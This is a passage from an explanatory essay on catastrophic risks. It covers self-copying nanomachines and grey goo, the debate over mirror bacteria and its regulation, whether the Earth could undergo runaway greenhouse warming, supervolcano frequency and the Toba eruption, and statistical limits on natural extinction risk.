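Fast machines could also be detected by their heat. Freitas considers machines that copy themselves every 100 seconds until they have warmed the Earth to 27°C, then slow down to hold that temperature. They would reach it after consuming only 0.001% of the biosphere. Consuming the rest would take another seven months, during which infrared satellites could detect them. Machines slow enough to avoid detection by their heat would need many years, and plants might grow back as fast as the machines consumed them.

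An early warning is useful only if someone can respond. In Freitas's fastest scenario, which he calls gray dust, airborne machines live on sunlight and carbon dioxide. They would cover the sky in about two days, and only the last three and a half hours would follow the first measurable dimming of the Sun. He suggests that sensitive dust monitors could raise the alarm earlier, and that other tiny machines, also hypothetical, could then sweep the air with a fine net. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that the computer scientist Bill Joy considered a "nanoshield" of this kind too dangerous to deploy.

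Freitas makes a strong case that machines of the kind he expected could not destroy the biosphere in days, but he does not show that a world without defences would survive a slower attack.

### Could anyone build an assembler?

The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that Drexler's assemblers were impossible. He said a machine that controlled every atom in a chemical reaction would need many tiny fingers, which would be too fat to fit into the space. The fingers would also be too sticky, because atoms would bond to them and not come off.

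Drexler replied that his assemblers would have no such fingers. They would hold reactive molecules in the right positions to react, as the protein-building machinery in living cells does. In their published exchange of 2003, Smalley answered that this machinery works in water, which restricts what it can make. Drexler said his machines would work in a vacuum.

Neither man had an experiment that could settle the matter, but their dispute narrowed it to whether dry machines, built from materials such as diamond, could copy themselves and outcompete living things. Bacteria already show that wet molecular machines can copy themselves.

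In July 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering judged self-copying machines too far off to concern regulators. They were more worried that tiny manufactured particles might be toxic.

Chris Phoenix and Drexler gave another reason for calm that year in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, arguing that a free-roaming, self-copying machine would be a needlessly complicated and inefficient way to make anything. A better design is a small factory, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes as rows of fixed molecular arms along a conveyor belt. Such a factory could make the parts for a second one, but only if people supplied the raw materials, power and instructions. It couldn't move around or digest a tree, so a fault would probably just stop it. Drexler said in 2004 that he wished he had never used the term "gray goo".

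By 2026 nobody had announced a general-purpose assembler of either kind. The closest experiments depend heavily on human help. In 2023 Feng Zhou and colleagues described a DNA robot, about 100 nanometres across, that can grip pieces of DNA, join them and make copies of itself. It needs a solution of prepared parts, rather than natural material such as leaves, and the researchers control each step with heat and ultraviolet light.

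### Why weapons remained a worry

To become grey goo by accident, a factory machine would need many abilities that its designers had no reason to include, such as finding food and digesting every kind of living tissue. Freitas therefore thinks accidental goo is "highly unlikely". A weapons designer could include those abilities on purpose, which helps explain why Bostrom's 2002 list and the 2008 survey both rank misuse of nanotechnology far above accidents.

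A weapon also would not have to eat the biosphere. Freitas describes machines that multiply quietly, then stop copying and start to destroy. By his estimate, about 42 grams of them could kill a 70 kg person in one second by tearing through tissue. For everyone alive, that comes to:

0.042 kg × 8 billion ≈ 340 million kg

This is less than a ten-millionth of the mass of the living world. Building that many machines would release about as much energy as humanity uses in half an hour, so the heat limit that protects the biosphere would not protect people. Attackers would still have to get the machines into everyone, and defenders could prepare their own machines in advance.

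Nanotechnology could also make war more dangerous without self-copying weapons. *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list reply from May 2000, predicts that the first military products would be better fighter jets and mass-produced nuclear weapons. On this view, the world might not last long enough to face grey goo, so Freitas's limits would offer little reassurance.

*Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) recounts that Joy wanted humanity to give up such technologies, and that the campaign group ETC called for a moratorium on nanotechnology research. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* argues against a ban, on the grounds that it would fail and would mainly hold back the responsible groups who might otherwise build defences. Both positions assume that assemblers are possible, which is still in doubt.

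### Mirror bacteria

Smalley's objection does not apply to a self-copying machine that works in water, and a mirror bacterium would be one. Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. A laboratory might eventually make one, though evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it proceeds in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once.

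In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that nobody should create mirror bacteria. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) write that most of them were sceptical of the danger at first. Two of the group explained in Think Global Health that some had spent years working towards the technology.

Living things recognise one another largely by the shapes of their molecules, and a reversed molecule may fit as badly as a right-hand glove on a left hand. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells normally inspect, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small gaps in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy body clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they could multiply until they killed their host. They would not need to be adapted to any one species, so the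 same microbe might infect people, livestock and crops.

The same mismatch could protect mirror bacteria outdoors. The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would therefore escape one of the main checks that keep ordinary bacteria from doubling indefinitely.

Food, the other check, would limit mirror bacteria more. Many nutrients also have a handedness, and mirror bacteria would struggle to use the common forms. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* describes suitable nutrients as relatively scarce, but notes that a population without predators might still grow. Adamala and colleagues add that some common bacteria can live on nutrients with no handedness, which are available in many environments and inside animals. Mirror bacteria would therefore be unlikely to consume the biosphere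 as grey goo would, but the fear is that they would settle permanently in soil and water and keep infecting people, animals and plants.

No mirror bacteria exist to study, so the evidence for this comes from mirror molecules and ordinary bacteria. A mirror protein's failure to trigger antibodies does not establish that a mirror microbe would kill most species, and an immune system might retain some defences that do not depend on handedness. Adamala and colleagues call their analysis uncertain and say only that they cannot rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Even that outcome might leave survivors, although they would have to find food in badly damaged ecosystems.

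*Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) describes a proposal from the universities of Strathclyde and Durham that calls the threat from mirror bacteria "low-likelihood but high-severity". Unlike the risk from a volcano, the likelihood depends mostly on whether anyone builds the bacteria.

Scientists could make mirror bacteria depend on a substance that does not occur in nature, but evolution, human error or another engineer could undo this safeguard. Mirror antibiotics might protect some patients and resistant crops some farms, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean. Adamala and colleagues therefore believe the only adequate defence is never to make mirror bacteria, rather than to develop the technology and its defences together, as Freitas and Merkle recommended for nanotechnology.

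### Preventing mirror bacteria

There is still time to act. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. The scientists who issued the 2024 warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

Few people defend making mirror bacteria. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, one of the 38, as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" on this. It is harder to decide which earlier research to restrict. Individual mirror molecules cannot copy themselves, and because the body breaks them down slowly, they could make long-lasting medicines. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board considers the risks from such molecules low and those from self-copying mirror life extraordinarily high, according to United Nations University's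 summary of the Board's brief. Adamala and colleagues want no new limits on most work with mirror molecules, but they would stop anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. ECOticias, an environmental news site, reports that scientists who met in Manchester in 2025 agreed about the danger of a living mirror microbe but still debated how to handle the research that comes before it.

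Most of the early steps were voluntary. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not fund such work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, proposed an international code of conduct that could help lead to regulation.

The United States went further in July 2026, when the White House approved its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026), in *Why New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Controversial*, reports that the policy denies federal money to mirror-life research. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose existing federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for five years. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function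 Policy* (2026) reported that the policy would take effect in mid-November.

Some scientists think the policy's vague wording could hinder useful work on infectious diseases. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favoured stricter oversight, told Huxiu's source that the rules could be too loose or too strict. They also leave a large gap, because the government can't control privately funded research unless Congress passes a law. As of September, no country had banned mirror-life research.

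To detect mirror bacteria if prevention fails, researchers at Strathclyde and Durham propose adding fluorescent dyes to a sample and measuring which way the emitted light twists. Mirror molecules should twist it the opposite way from ordinary ones. The researchers have not yet tested the method, but they can start with ordinary cells and develop it without building a mirror bacterium.

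## Could the Earth warm without limit?

Freitas's speed limit on grey goo depends on a warmer Earth radiating more heat into space, which eventually stops the warming. In a runaway greenhouse, the surface gets hotter but no more heat escapes, so the warming continues until the oceans have evaporated.

Venus probably went through runaway warming. It receives nearly twice as much sunlight as the Earth, and its surface is now about 450°C. The ratio of heavy to ordinary hydrogen is about a hundred times higher there than on Earth. This suggests that Venus once had far more water, and that the lighter hydrogen escaped into space.

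### How the heat stops escaping

On average, each square metre of the Earth absorbs 239.4 watts of sunlight and gives off 238.5 watts of heat. The difference of 0.9 watts is warming the planet.

Warming feeds itself through water vapour, and also through melting ice, because dark ocean absorbs more sunlight than ice does. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler (2026), in *Don’t panic*, uses f for the further warming that each degree of warming causes through such feedbacks:

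total warming = initial warming × (1 + f + f² + f³ + …) = initial warming ÷ (1 − f)

Each round of feedback adds f times as much warming as the round before, so the warming levels off if f is below 1. Dessler puts f between 0.5 and 0.75 for all the feedbacks together, which means they multiply the initial warming by two to four. Warming would run away only if f reached 1.

The Earth could warm without limit if its atmosphere became very humid. Much of its heat now leaves through a band of infrared wavelengths that water vapour hardly absorbs. Enough vapour would block this band too, and heat could then escape only from high in the atmosphere, above most of the vapour. The temperature at that height depends on the conditions at which water condenses, not on how hot the ground is. Heating the ground further would add vapour below without warming the layer that radiates into space, so the escaping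 heat would stop increasing.

*Low simulated radiation limit for runaway greenhouse climates* (Goldblatt, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) puts the limit on heat loss to space in a runaway greenhouse at 282 watts per square metre, down from an earlier estimate of 310. Later studies have broadly confirmed the lower figure, according to *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026). A planet at this limit would lose heat only as fast as a black surface at −8°C, even if its ground were at several hundred degrees.

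The gap between the ceiling and today's absorbed sunlight is:

282 − 239.4 = 42.6 watts per square metre

The Earth would have to absorb about 18% more sunlight to close it.

Even runaway warming would eventually stop, though only after the oceans were gone and everything was dead. At roughly 1,100 to 1,300°C, heat would begin to escape at shorter wavelengths, which water vapour absorbs weakly.

### Could carbon dioxide trigger a runaway?

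Carbon dioxide traps heat but does not increase the sunlight reaching Earth. When people add more of it, the surface warms until the heat escaping to space again matches the absorbed sunlight, which is well below the limit on how much heat a moist atmosphere can emit. Goldblatt and Watson (2012) therefore conclude in *The Runaway Greenhouse* that carbon dioxide probably could not cause a full runaway, even in principle.

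They also considered whether the Earth could become dark enough to absorb the extra sunlight. The share of sunlight it reflects would have to fall from about 30% to 16%, which would add 45 watts per square metre. Removing every low cloud would add about 25 watts and replacing all land with darker ocean would add 5, for a total of only about 30.

Dessler reaches a similar conclusion by another route. Each doubling of carbon dioxide traps about 4 watts per square metre, so a gap of at least 40 watts would take ten doublings:

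280 parts per million (ppm) before industry × 2¹⁰ ≈ 287,000 ppm

Carbon dioxide would then make up more than a quarter of the air. This estimate treats trapped heat as if it were extra sunlight, and Goldblatt and Watson's argument suggests that is too pessimistic. Dessler thinks it quite unlikely that there is anywhere near enough fossil fuel to reach that level.

In the 2013 calculation, a cloudless atmosphere full of steam would absorb up to 294 watts of sunlight per square metre but could give off only 282. If the Earth were ever in that state, today's sunlight could keep it there. The planet may therefore have two stable climates, and the danger depends on how hard it is to get from the present one to the steam-filled one.

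What keeps the Earth in the cooler state is that, over a range of higher temperatures, it would give off more heat than it absorbed and cool down again. Greenhouse gases shrink this margin, as Goldblatt and colleagues calculated:

| Greenhouse gases in the atmosphere | Largest excess of escaping heat, watts per square metre |
|---|---|
| Preindustrial | 24 |
| Year 2100, very high emissions | 18 |
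| Extreme human emissions | 8 |
| 30,000 ppm of carbon dioxide | none |

The carbon dioxide level in the last row is about a hundred times the preindustrial level. The calculation also leaves out most of what clouds do, because it represents the whole atmosphere as one column of air and imitates low clouds by making the ground brighter. Later calculations with similar data on water vapour but a different method suggest that the Earth would probably stay stable. Under the most alarming assumptions, which nobody considers realistic, the model came close to a runaway at about 12 times the preindustrial level of carbon dioxide. That margin is uncomfortably narrow, since burning fossil fuels might raise the level tenfold at most.

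The climate scientist James Hansen helped make the idea famous. He wrote in 2009 that if people burned all the coal, oil and gas, and then the tar sands and tar shale, a Venus-like runaway would be "a dead certainty". He had relied on a climate model that stopped working at 16 times the usual carbon dioxide. *Climate Sensitivity, Sea Level, and Atmospheric CO2* (2012), on which Hansen was the lead author, concluded that no plausible human emissions could cause a true runaway. In *Runaway Climate* (2026), Hansen calls his earlier discussion flawed, because the model's failure only meant that he had pushed it beyond its valid range. He still uses the word "runaway", but for a point of no return, such as an unstoppable ice-sheet collapse.

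### A hot climate short of a runaway

A planet's temperature could stabilise at a lethal level long before its oceans evaporated. In a moist greenhouse, water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere, where sunlight splits it and the hydrogen escapes into space. Losing an ocean this way takes geological ages, but the heat would kill people much sooner.

In *Transition to a Moist Greenhouse with CO2 and solar forcing*, Popp, Schmidt and Marotzke (2016) simulated a planet covered entirely by water. When they raised carbon dioxide to 1,520 ppm, changes in the clouds made the climate unstable, and the average sea surface warmed to more than 57°C before settling. Halving carbon dioxide did not bring back the cooler climate.

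1,520 ppm is only about five times the preindustrial level, so people could conceivably reach it. But the simulated planet had no continents or sea ice and started about 6°C warmer than the Earth. In a related version of the model, carbon dioxide would have to quadruple to warm the Earth that much. By this rough comparison, the real threshold would be nearer 6,000 ppm, more than twice what a tenfold increase would produce.

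Other estimates are of the same order. Goldblatt and Watson cite a threshold somewhat over 10,000 ppm. *The Role of Tectonic Luck in Long-Term Habitability of Abiotic Earth-like Planets* (2025) cites studies that put it as low as about 6,000 ppm, and describes the figure as still debated. According to the paper, a full runaway is likely unreachable at the Sun's present brightness.

The Sun will eventually cause a runaway even without human emissions. *Validation of Habitable Zone Limits with a New Radiative-Convective Equilibrium Climate Model* (2026) puts the threshold at 7% more sunlight than the Earth gets now. *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM* (Chaverot, Bolmont and Turbet, 2023) used a three-dimensional model with winds and clouds. With today's continents and 376 ppm of carbon dioxide, the runaway began at 375 watts of incoming sunlight per square metre,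 about 10% more than now. Without carbon dioxide, it began at 400 watts. Greenhouse gases therefore made a runaway easier to start, but it still needed a brighter Sun than today's. In another three-dimensional model, described in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (2026), the Earth avoided a runaway with up to 21% more sunlight.

The Sun brightens by about 1% every 100 million years, so these results put runaway warming between 700 million and just over 2 billion years from now.

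### What the hot periods of the past show

About 50 million years ago, in the Eocene, the Earth was roughly 10°C warmer than now and the Arctic was free of frost. Goldblatt and colleagues put carbon dioxide at a few thousand ppm, though other reconstructions give less than 2,000. The Sun was about 1% dimmer, but that offset only about half the warming effect of a doubling of carbon dioxide. Runaway warming did not follow, which is good evidence that the smaller increases now expected would not cause it either.

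This evidence has the same bias as the cosmic-ray evidence, because nobody could live on a planet that runaway warming had sterilised. We also cannot tell from the Eocene how much more warming the Earth could have withstood.

Much earlier, ice covered most of the planet, and by one estimate it melted only when carbon dioxide reached about 10% of the atmosphere. The Earth did not warm without limit then, but the Sun was 6% dimmer, so this is weaker evidence about what could happen today.

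Rapid warming also fed itself and then stopped several times in Earth's past. As the global ice melted, the ocean it uncovered absorbed more sunlight and melted more ice, until little ice remained. Hansen points out that most feedbacks end this way, when whatever drives them runs out. Only water vapour has a practically unlimited supply, and his group's model shows no runaway warming from it.

### How hot could it realistically get?

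The standard measure is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Without feedbacks it would be about 1.2°C, so Dessler's formula gives:

climate sensitivity = 1.2°C ÷ (1 − f)

The United Nations climate panel's likely range of 2.5–4°C puts f between about 0.5 and 0.7. Hansen prefers 4–4.8°C, which puts f between 0.7 and 0.75.

The formula also helps explain why very high sensitivities are hard to rule out. Raising f from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.6°C to the sensitivity, but raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 2°C, and from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 6°C, so small errors in measuring feedbacks matter most when f is already high. Some experiments with climate models have produced sensitivities above 10°C, but Goldblatt and Watson note that these don't fit the record of past climates.

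Actual warming also depends on emissions. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) puts warming by 2100 at 2.7°C above the preindustrial level under current policies, with an upper estimate of 3.4°C, and at 1.9°C if governments keep every promise they have announced. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) expects 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if countries fulfil their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). UNEP now considers at least a temporary breach of the 1.5°C target "inevitable", Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports. Temperatures would keep rising after 2100 under current policies.

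These projections may miss tipping points. In the Eos article *Earth's Climate May Go from Greenhouse to Hothouse*, one of the scientists behind Ripple, Wolf and colleagues' *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory* (2026) said that more than 2°C of warming would bring a high risk of crossing some tipping points. There is "no precise answer" to whether enough would be crossed to push the planet into a hothouse.

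Chavez, Rombouts and Ghil (2026), in *A stable hothouse triggered by a tipping mechanism*, model how very high emissions could tip the climate into a stable state about 10°C warmer than today. In their model, this happens because algae darken the ice on land, so that it absorbs more sunlight, and plants that cannot adapt to the heat take up less carbon. The model matches past temperatures well, with a smaller error than most of the 42 larger climate models they compared it with. But past temperatures cannot test that jump, because it has not happened. The model also averages over the whole planet, which leaves out regional differences, and it tips under an emissions scenario well above the current path. Chavez and colleagues consider a Venus-like runaway not very plausible.

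### Losing the low clouds

Stratocumulus clouds, the low grey sheets common off coasts such as California's and Peru's, shade about 6.5% of the Earth's surface. Their tops cool by radiating heat upwards. The cooled air sinks and stirs up moisture from the sea, which sustains the clouds.

Greenhouse gases above the clouds send more heat back down, so the tops cool less. In simulations of a patch of subtropical ocean, the clouds survived at 1,200 ppm of carbon dioxide but broke up at about 1,300. These figures count other greenhouse gases as the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. The clouds had reduced absorbed sunlight by about 110 watts per square metre where they occurred, and the scattered clouds that replaced them reduced it by only 10. Allowing 1.2°C of global warming for each watt gives:

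(110 − 10) × 6.5% × 1.2°C ≈ 8°C

This would add to the warming from the greenhouse gases. The rise from 280 to 1,300 ppm is about 2.2 doublings, or 6.6°C at a sensitivity of 3°C per doubling, so the total would be close to 15°C. Carbon Brief's *Extreme CO2 levels could trigger clouds tipping point* reports that the clouds returned only when carbon dioxide fell below 300 ppm, which is lower than today's level.

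Ordinary climate models show no such collapse even at 9,000 ppm, but they divide the atmosphere into blocks far too large to represent these clouds properly. They also struggle to reproduce the frost-free Arctic of the Eocene without implausible amounts of carbon dioxide, and cloud loss could explain why. The threshold is much less certain than the mechanism. It rose to about 2,200 ppm when the simulations let the sinking air above the clouds weaken more, and the clouds then returned when carbon dioxide fell to 1,900 ppm. Reaching even 1,300 ppm this century would require emissions far higher than current policies imply.

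### Could severe warming kill everyone?

People cool themselves by sweating, which works only if the sweat evaporates. The wet-bulb temperature, measured with a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, combines heat and humidity. Air at 45°C and 50% humidity has a wet-bulb temperature of about 35°C. At that level, even a healthy person resting in the shade with plenty of water would overheat and die within hours. Experiments on young adults suggest that dangerous overheating can begin at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31°C in humid conditions.

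Enough warming would make much of the planet too hot to live in without artificial cooling. Outdoor work and farming would become impossible in those areas for at least part of the year. The polar regions would be much milder than the rest of the planet, as they were in the Eocene. Humans would die out only if the people living near the poles also failed to grow food or keep their communities going.

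In Hansen's worst case, people burn all fossil fuels within a century or two. He estimates that this would raise carbon dioxide to eight times its original level. That is three doublings, or 12°C of warming if each doubling adds 4°C. Land warms about 1.5 times as much as the global average, so the average rise on land would be about 18°C. Hansen thinks this might threaten humanity's existence. But current energy trends would have to reverse, and people would have to keep burning fuel through decades of worsening disasters.

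ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both consider the direct risk of extinction from climate change very low. Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in their 2022 paper "Climate Endgame" that the worst cases, including extinction, are "dangerously unexplored", and that warming could also make other threats worse. Critics replied that climate research already pays too much attention to scenarios with implausibly high emissions. Both complaints could be justified, because researchers can assume very high emissions but examine only effects such as crop yields or sea level, and not whether societies would collapse.

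Kemp's argument is a good reason to study extreme warming, but a shortage of research does not make extinction more likely. Ord's estimate for climate change, 1 in 1,000 over the century, already leaves considerable room for the unknown. RAND puts the chance of more than 4°C of warming below 1%. If smaller rises could not cause an existential catastrophe, Ord's figure would imply at least a 10% chance that warming above 4°C would:

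0.1% ÷ 1% = 10%

Anyone who thinks that humanity would almost certainly recover from 5°C or 6°C of warming should therefore find Ord's estimate too high.

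## Supervolcanoes and what humanity's survival so far shows

Unlike extreme warming, a supereruption would threaten people with cold. Ash and hot gas would kill people near the volcano. The danger to everyone else comes from sulphur dioxide, which a large eruption throws into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. There it turns into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid, which spread around the world and reflect sunlight. Until the droplets fall out a few years later, cold summers and late frosts could ruin harvests, and most of the victims would starve, as in a nuclear winter.

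The best-measured large eruption, Pinatubo in the Philippines, was far smaller than a supervolcanic eruption. It released about 18 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 1991 and cooled the world by about 0.3°C. McGraw and Polvani (2025) report that tree rings show about 1°C of summer cooling, for one to three years, after the three largest eruptions of the last thousand years. Estimates of Toba's sulphur dioxide release range from 70 million to 6.6 billion tonnes.

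Drought might be a greater danger than cold. Raiter, McGraw and Polvani (2025) suggest that the worst effect of a very large eruption might be a severe loss of rainfall. But McGraw and Polvani conclude that changes in rainfall would probably be modest nearly everywhere. They note that tree rings sensitive to rainfall show nothing unusual around the time of the largest eruption of the last 6,000 years.

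### How often supervolcanoes erupt

The geological record is incomplete because erosion and later deposits hide old eruptions. Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, started with 1,379 eruptions from the last 100,000 years. They counted smaller eruptions only over the period for which the record looks complete, mostly the last 2,000 years, and went back 100,000 years only for the largest. They then fitted a smooth curve relating eruption size to frequency.

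One study estimated that an eruption of at least a trillion tonnes of material happens once every 17,000 years on average, with a 95% interval of 5,200 to 48,000 years. That corresponds to a chance of about 0.6% per century, with a range of 0.2% to 1.9%. An earlier study had put the average gap at 45,000 to 714,000 years, but it used 42 eruptions from the last 36 million years and probably missed many others.

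The new estimate relies heavily on the curve. Geologists know of only four eruptions near the trillion-tonne threshold in the last 100,000 years, and the curve implies about eight more that they haven't found. The curve could be misleading if the largest eruptions have different causes from smaller ones. Toba was about 12 times larger than the threshold, and eruptions of that size are much rarer.

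### Did Toba nearly end humanity?

The Toba eruption 74,000 years ago is the best available test of what a supereruption would do to humanity, because people lived through it. In the 1990s, researchers proposed that it had caused a volcanic winter and nearly wiped humanity out. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) repeats an estimate that only about 1,000 people may have survived, and calls supervolcanism perhaps the "single almost-realized existential catastrophe".

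Later fieldwork did not find the damage this would imply. Excavations in northern India and South Africa indicate that people kept living there through the eruption. Sediment from Lake Malawi, in East Africa, shows little change after the ash fell, although a local cooling of more than about 4°C should have killed off some of the lake's organisms. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) notes that most other great apes did not suffer a population crash at the time, with the possible exceptions of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans.

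A short disaster is still possible, because some of the climate records average over decades and might not show a few terrible years followed by a quick recovery. A handful of sites also cannot represent the whole world. But the case for near-extinction depends on a sharp fall in the human population around the time of the eruption, and researchers still dispute whether that happened.

### How cold would it get?

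Some climate models of eruptions on Toba's scale give 2–4°C of global cooling, while others give more than 8°C. *Severe Global Cooling After Volcanic Super-Eruptions?* (McGraw, DallaSanta and colleagues, 2024) traces nearly all of this difference to the size of the sulphuric acid droplets. For the same mass of sulphur, larger droplets reflect less sunlight but still trap heat rising from the ground. The cooling and warming effects cancel at a radius of about 2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre).

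After Pinatubo, the droplets grew to about 0.55 micrometres. For an eruption with 2,000 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, a common assumption for Toba, the formula is:

radius = 0.55 × (2,000 ÷ 18)ᵏ micrometres

The value of k is unknown. If all the extra sulphur forms new droplets, k is 0 and the radius stays at 0.55 micrometres. If it all collects on the same number of droplets as after Pinatubo, k is 1/3 and the radius reaches 2.6 micrometres, because a droplet's radius grows with the cube root of its volume. Across this range, the simulated effect of the eruption runs from about 11°C of cooling to about 2°C of warming.

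To narrow the range, McGraw and colleagues simulated the 1257 eruption of Samalas, in Indonesia, with four droplet sizes and compared the results with tree rings. The two smaller sizes produced far too much cooling, and the two larger ones fitted the tree rings better. They extend this result to supereruptions and conclude that global cooling is unlikely to exceed 1.5°C, however much sulphur reaches the stratosphere.

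That is a long extrapolation, because Samalas released only about 120 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide. Tree-ring records also give conflicting estimates of how much the world cooled, and nobody has measured the droplets from any eruption larger than Pinatubo. Still, the result fits the lack of damage around Toba. A few years at 1.5°C below normal could cause famine, but it is hard to see how that could kill everyone.

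Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from supervolcanoes at 1 in 10,000 per century. The chance of a supereruption is 0.6% per century, so his estimate implies that about one supereruption in 60 would cause such a catastrophe. Even that fraction looks high if McGraw and colleagues are right about the cooling.

### A limit on all natural risks together

Humanity's survival is also evidence about hazards that nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use it to limit the total risk of extinction from natural causes. Let m be the chance of extinction in any one year, and assume that it stays constant. By the same compounding as before, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − m)ᵀ, which for small m is very nearly:

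e^(−mT)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. To find the yearly risk that would have given our species only a 10% chance of lasting that long, set the expression equal to 0.1:

e^(−m × 200,000) = 0.1, so m × 200,000 = 2.3 and m ≈ 1 in 87,000

Any higher risk would make the actual record less than 10% likely. The table shows the same calculation for longer records, and the yearly risk at which the chance of survival would have been one in a million.

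| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly risk that makes survival 10% likely | Yearly risk that makes it one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

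The 10% limits range from about 1 in 870 per century for the shortest record to 1 in 8,700 for the longest. Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks is close to the limit for the longest record, so it depends on that record. That record is less direct evidence about our own species, because a genus can survive while species within it die out, as several human species did.

Other evidence is broadly consistent with these limits. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or a chance of about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species. This is well below the limit based on 200,000 years of survival, though slightly above the one based on 2 million. They also count 18 mass extinctions in the last 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

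The record also limits how deadly supereruptions can be. They occur about once every 17,000 years, so our species has lived through about twelve. If each one had a 20% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all twelve would have been 0.8¹², or about 7%.

Asteroid impacts large enough to threaten everyone are much rarer. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates of one impact every 500,000 years by an asteroid at least 1 km wide, and one every 6 million years by one at least 5 km wide. A large impact would also dim the sun with dust and sulphur, but *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold* (Baum, 2018) argues that the data are too thin to say how many people would die. Unlike magma underground, asteroids are visible through telescopes. The long-run chance of an impact by an asteroid wider than 1 km is 1 in 5,000 per century,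 but Ord puts the chance for the coming century at only 1 in 120,000, because astronomers have tracked most of the large ones and found none on course to hit the Earth.

### Would anyone have found a different record?

The survival record has the same bias as the cosmic-ray evidence, because nobody could look back on their own species' extinction. Ćirković and colleagues call the histories nobody could observe the "anthropic shadow" and argue that this shadow leads people to underestimate the most destructive hazards.

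Their example can be applied to 1,000 imaginary inhabited planets. Over a million years, each has a 50% chance of an eruption like Toba, and its inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving one. About 500 planets have no eruption, and inhabitants survive on about 50 of the rest. Of the 550 planets still inhabited, only 50, or 9%, have had an eruption. The true chance of an eruption was 50%, 5.5 times higher.

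Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far this bias could distort their limit. One of their models assumes that the ability to do science depends on a lucky step that could come at any time. If extinctions were frequent, only species that took this step early would survive to study their past, so that past would be short. At a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,000, it would typically span about 1,000 years, not our 200,000. In this model, the bias could raise the limit only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

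The limit fails if science almost never develops in less than about 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. People in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour spread across Europe and western Asia.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the limit needs no correction. He imagines a Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. The Martian could reasonably conclude from humanity's long survival that the risk of extinction is low. Thomas argues that people on Earth have the same facts and should reach the same conclusion, even though they could not have observed their own extinction.

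His argument also has a mathematical form. What we know is that humanity has survived T years and has learned to do science by now. The probability of both is:

e^(−mT) × (chance of having science by year T, given survival)

The second factor does not depend on m, so it reduces the likelihood of every possible value of m in the same proportion and leaves the comparison between high and low risks unchanged. Thomas thinks the 5.5-fold correction leaves out half of the evidence. Someone who learns how often past eruptions happened should also consider that a long history without a fatal one is a sign that dangerous eruptions are rare, and over a long record this cancels the correction.

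Thomas admits that parts of this reasoning depend on disputed ideas about what people can infer from being one observer rather than another. *A Pin and a Balloon* defends the anthropic shadow and applies it to runaway warming, arguing that the Earth may have stayed habitable for billions of years purely by chance. The dispute makes little difference for supervolcanoes unless science could hardly have arrived earlier. It matters more for hazards that would leave no survivors, because the past cannot contain any examples of them.

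### What the limit leaves out

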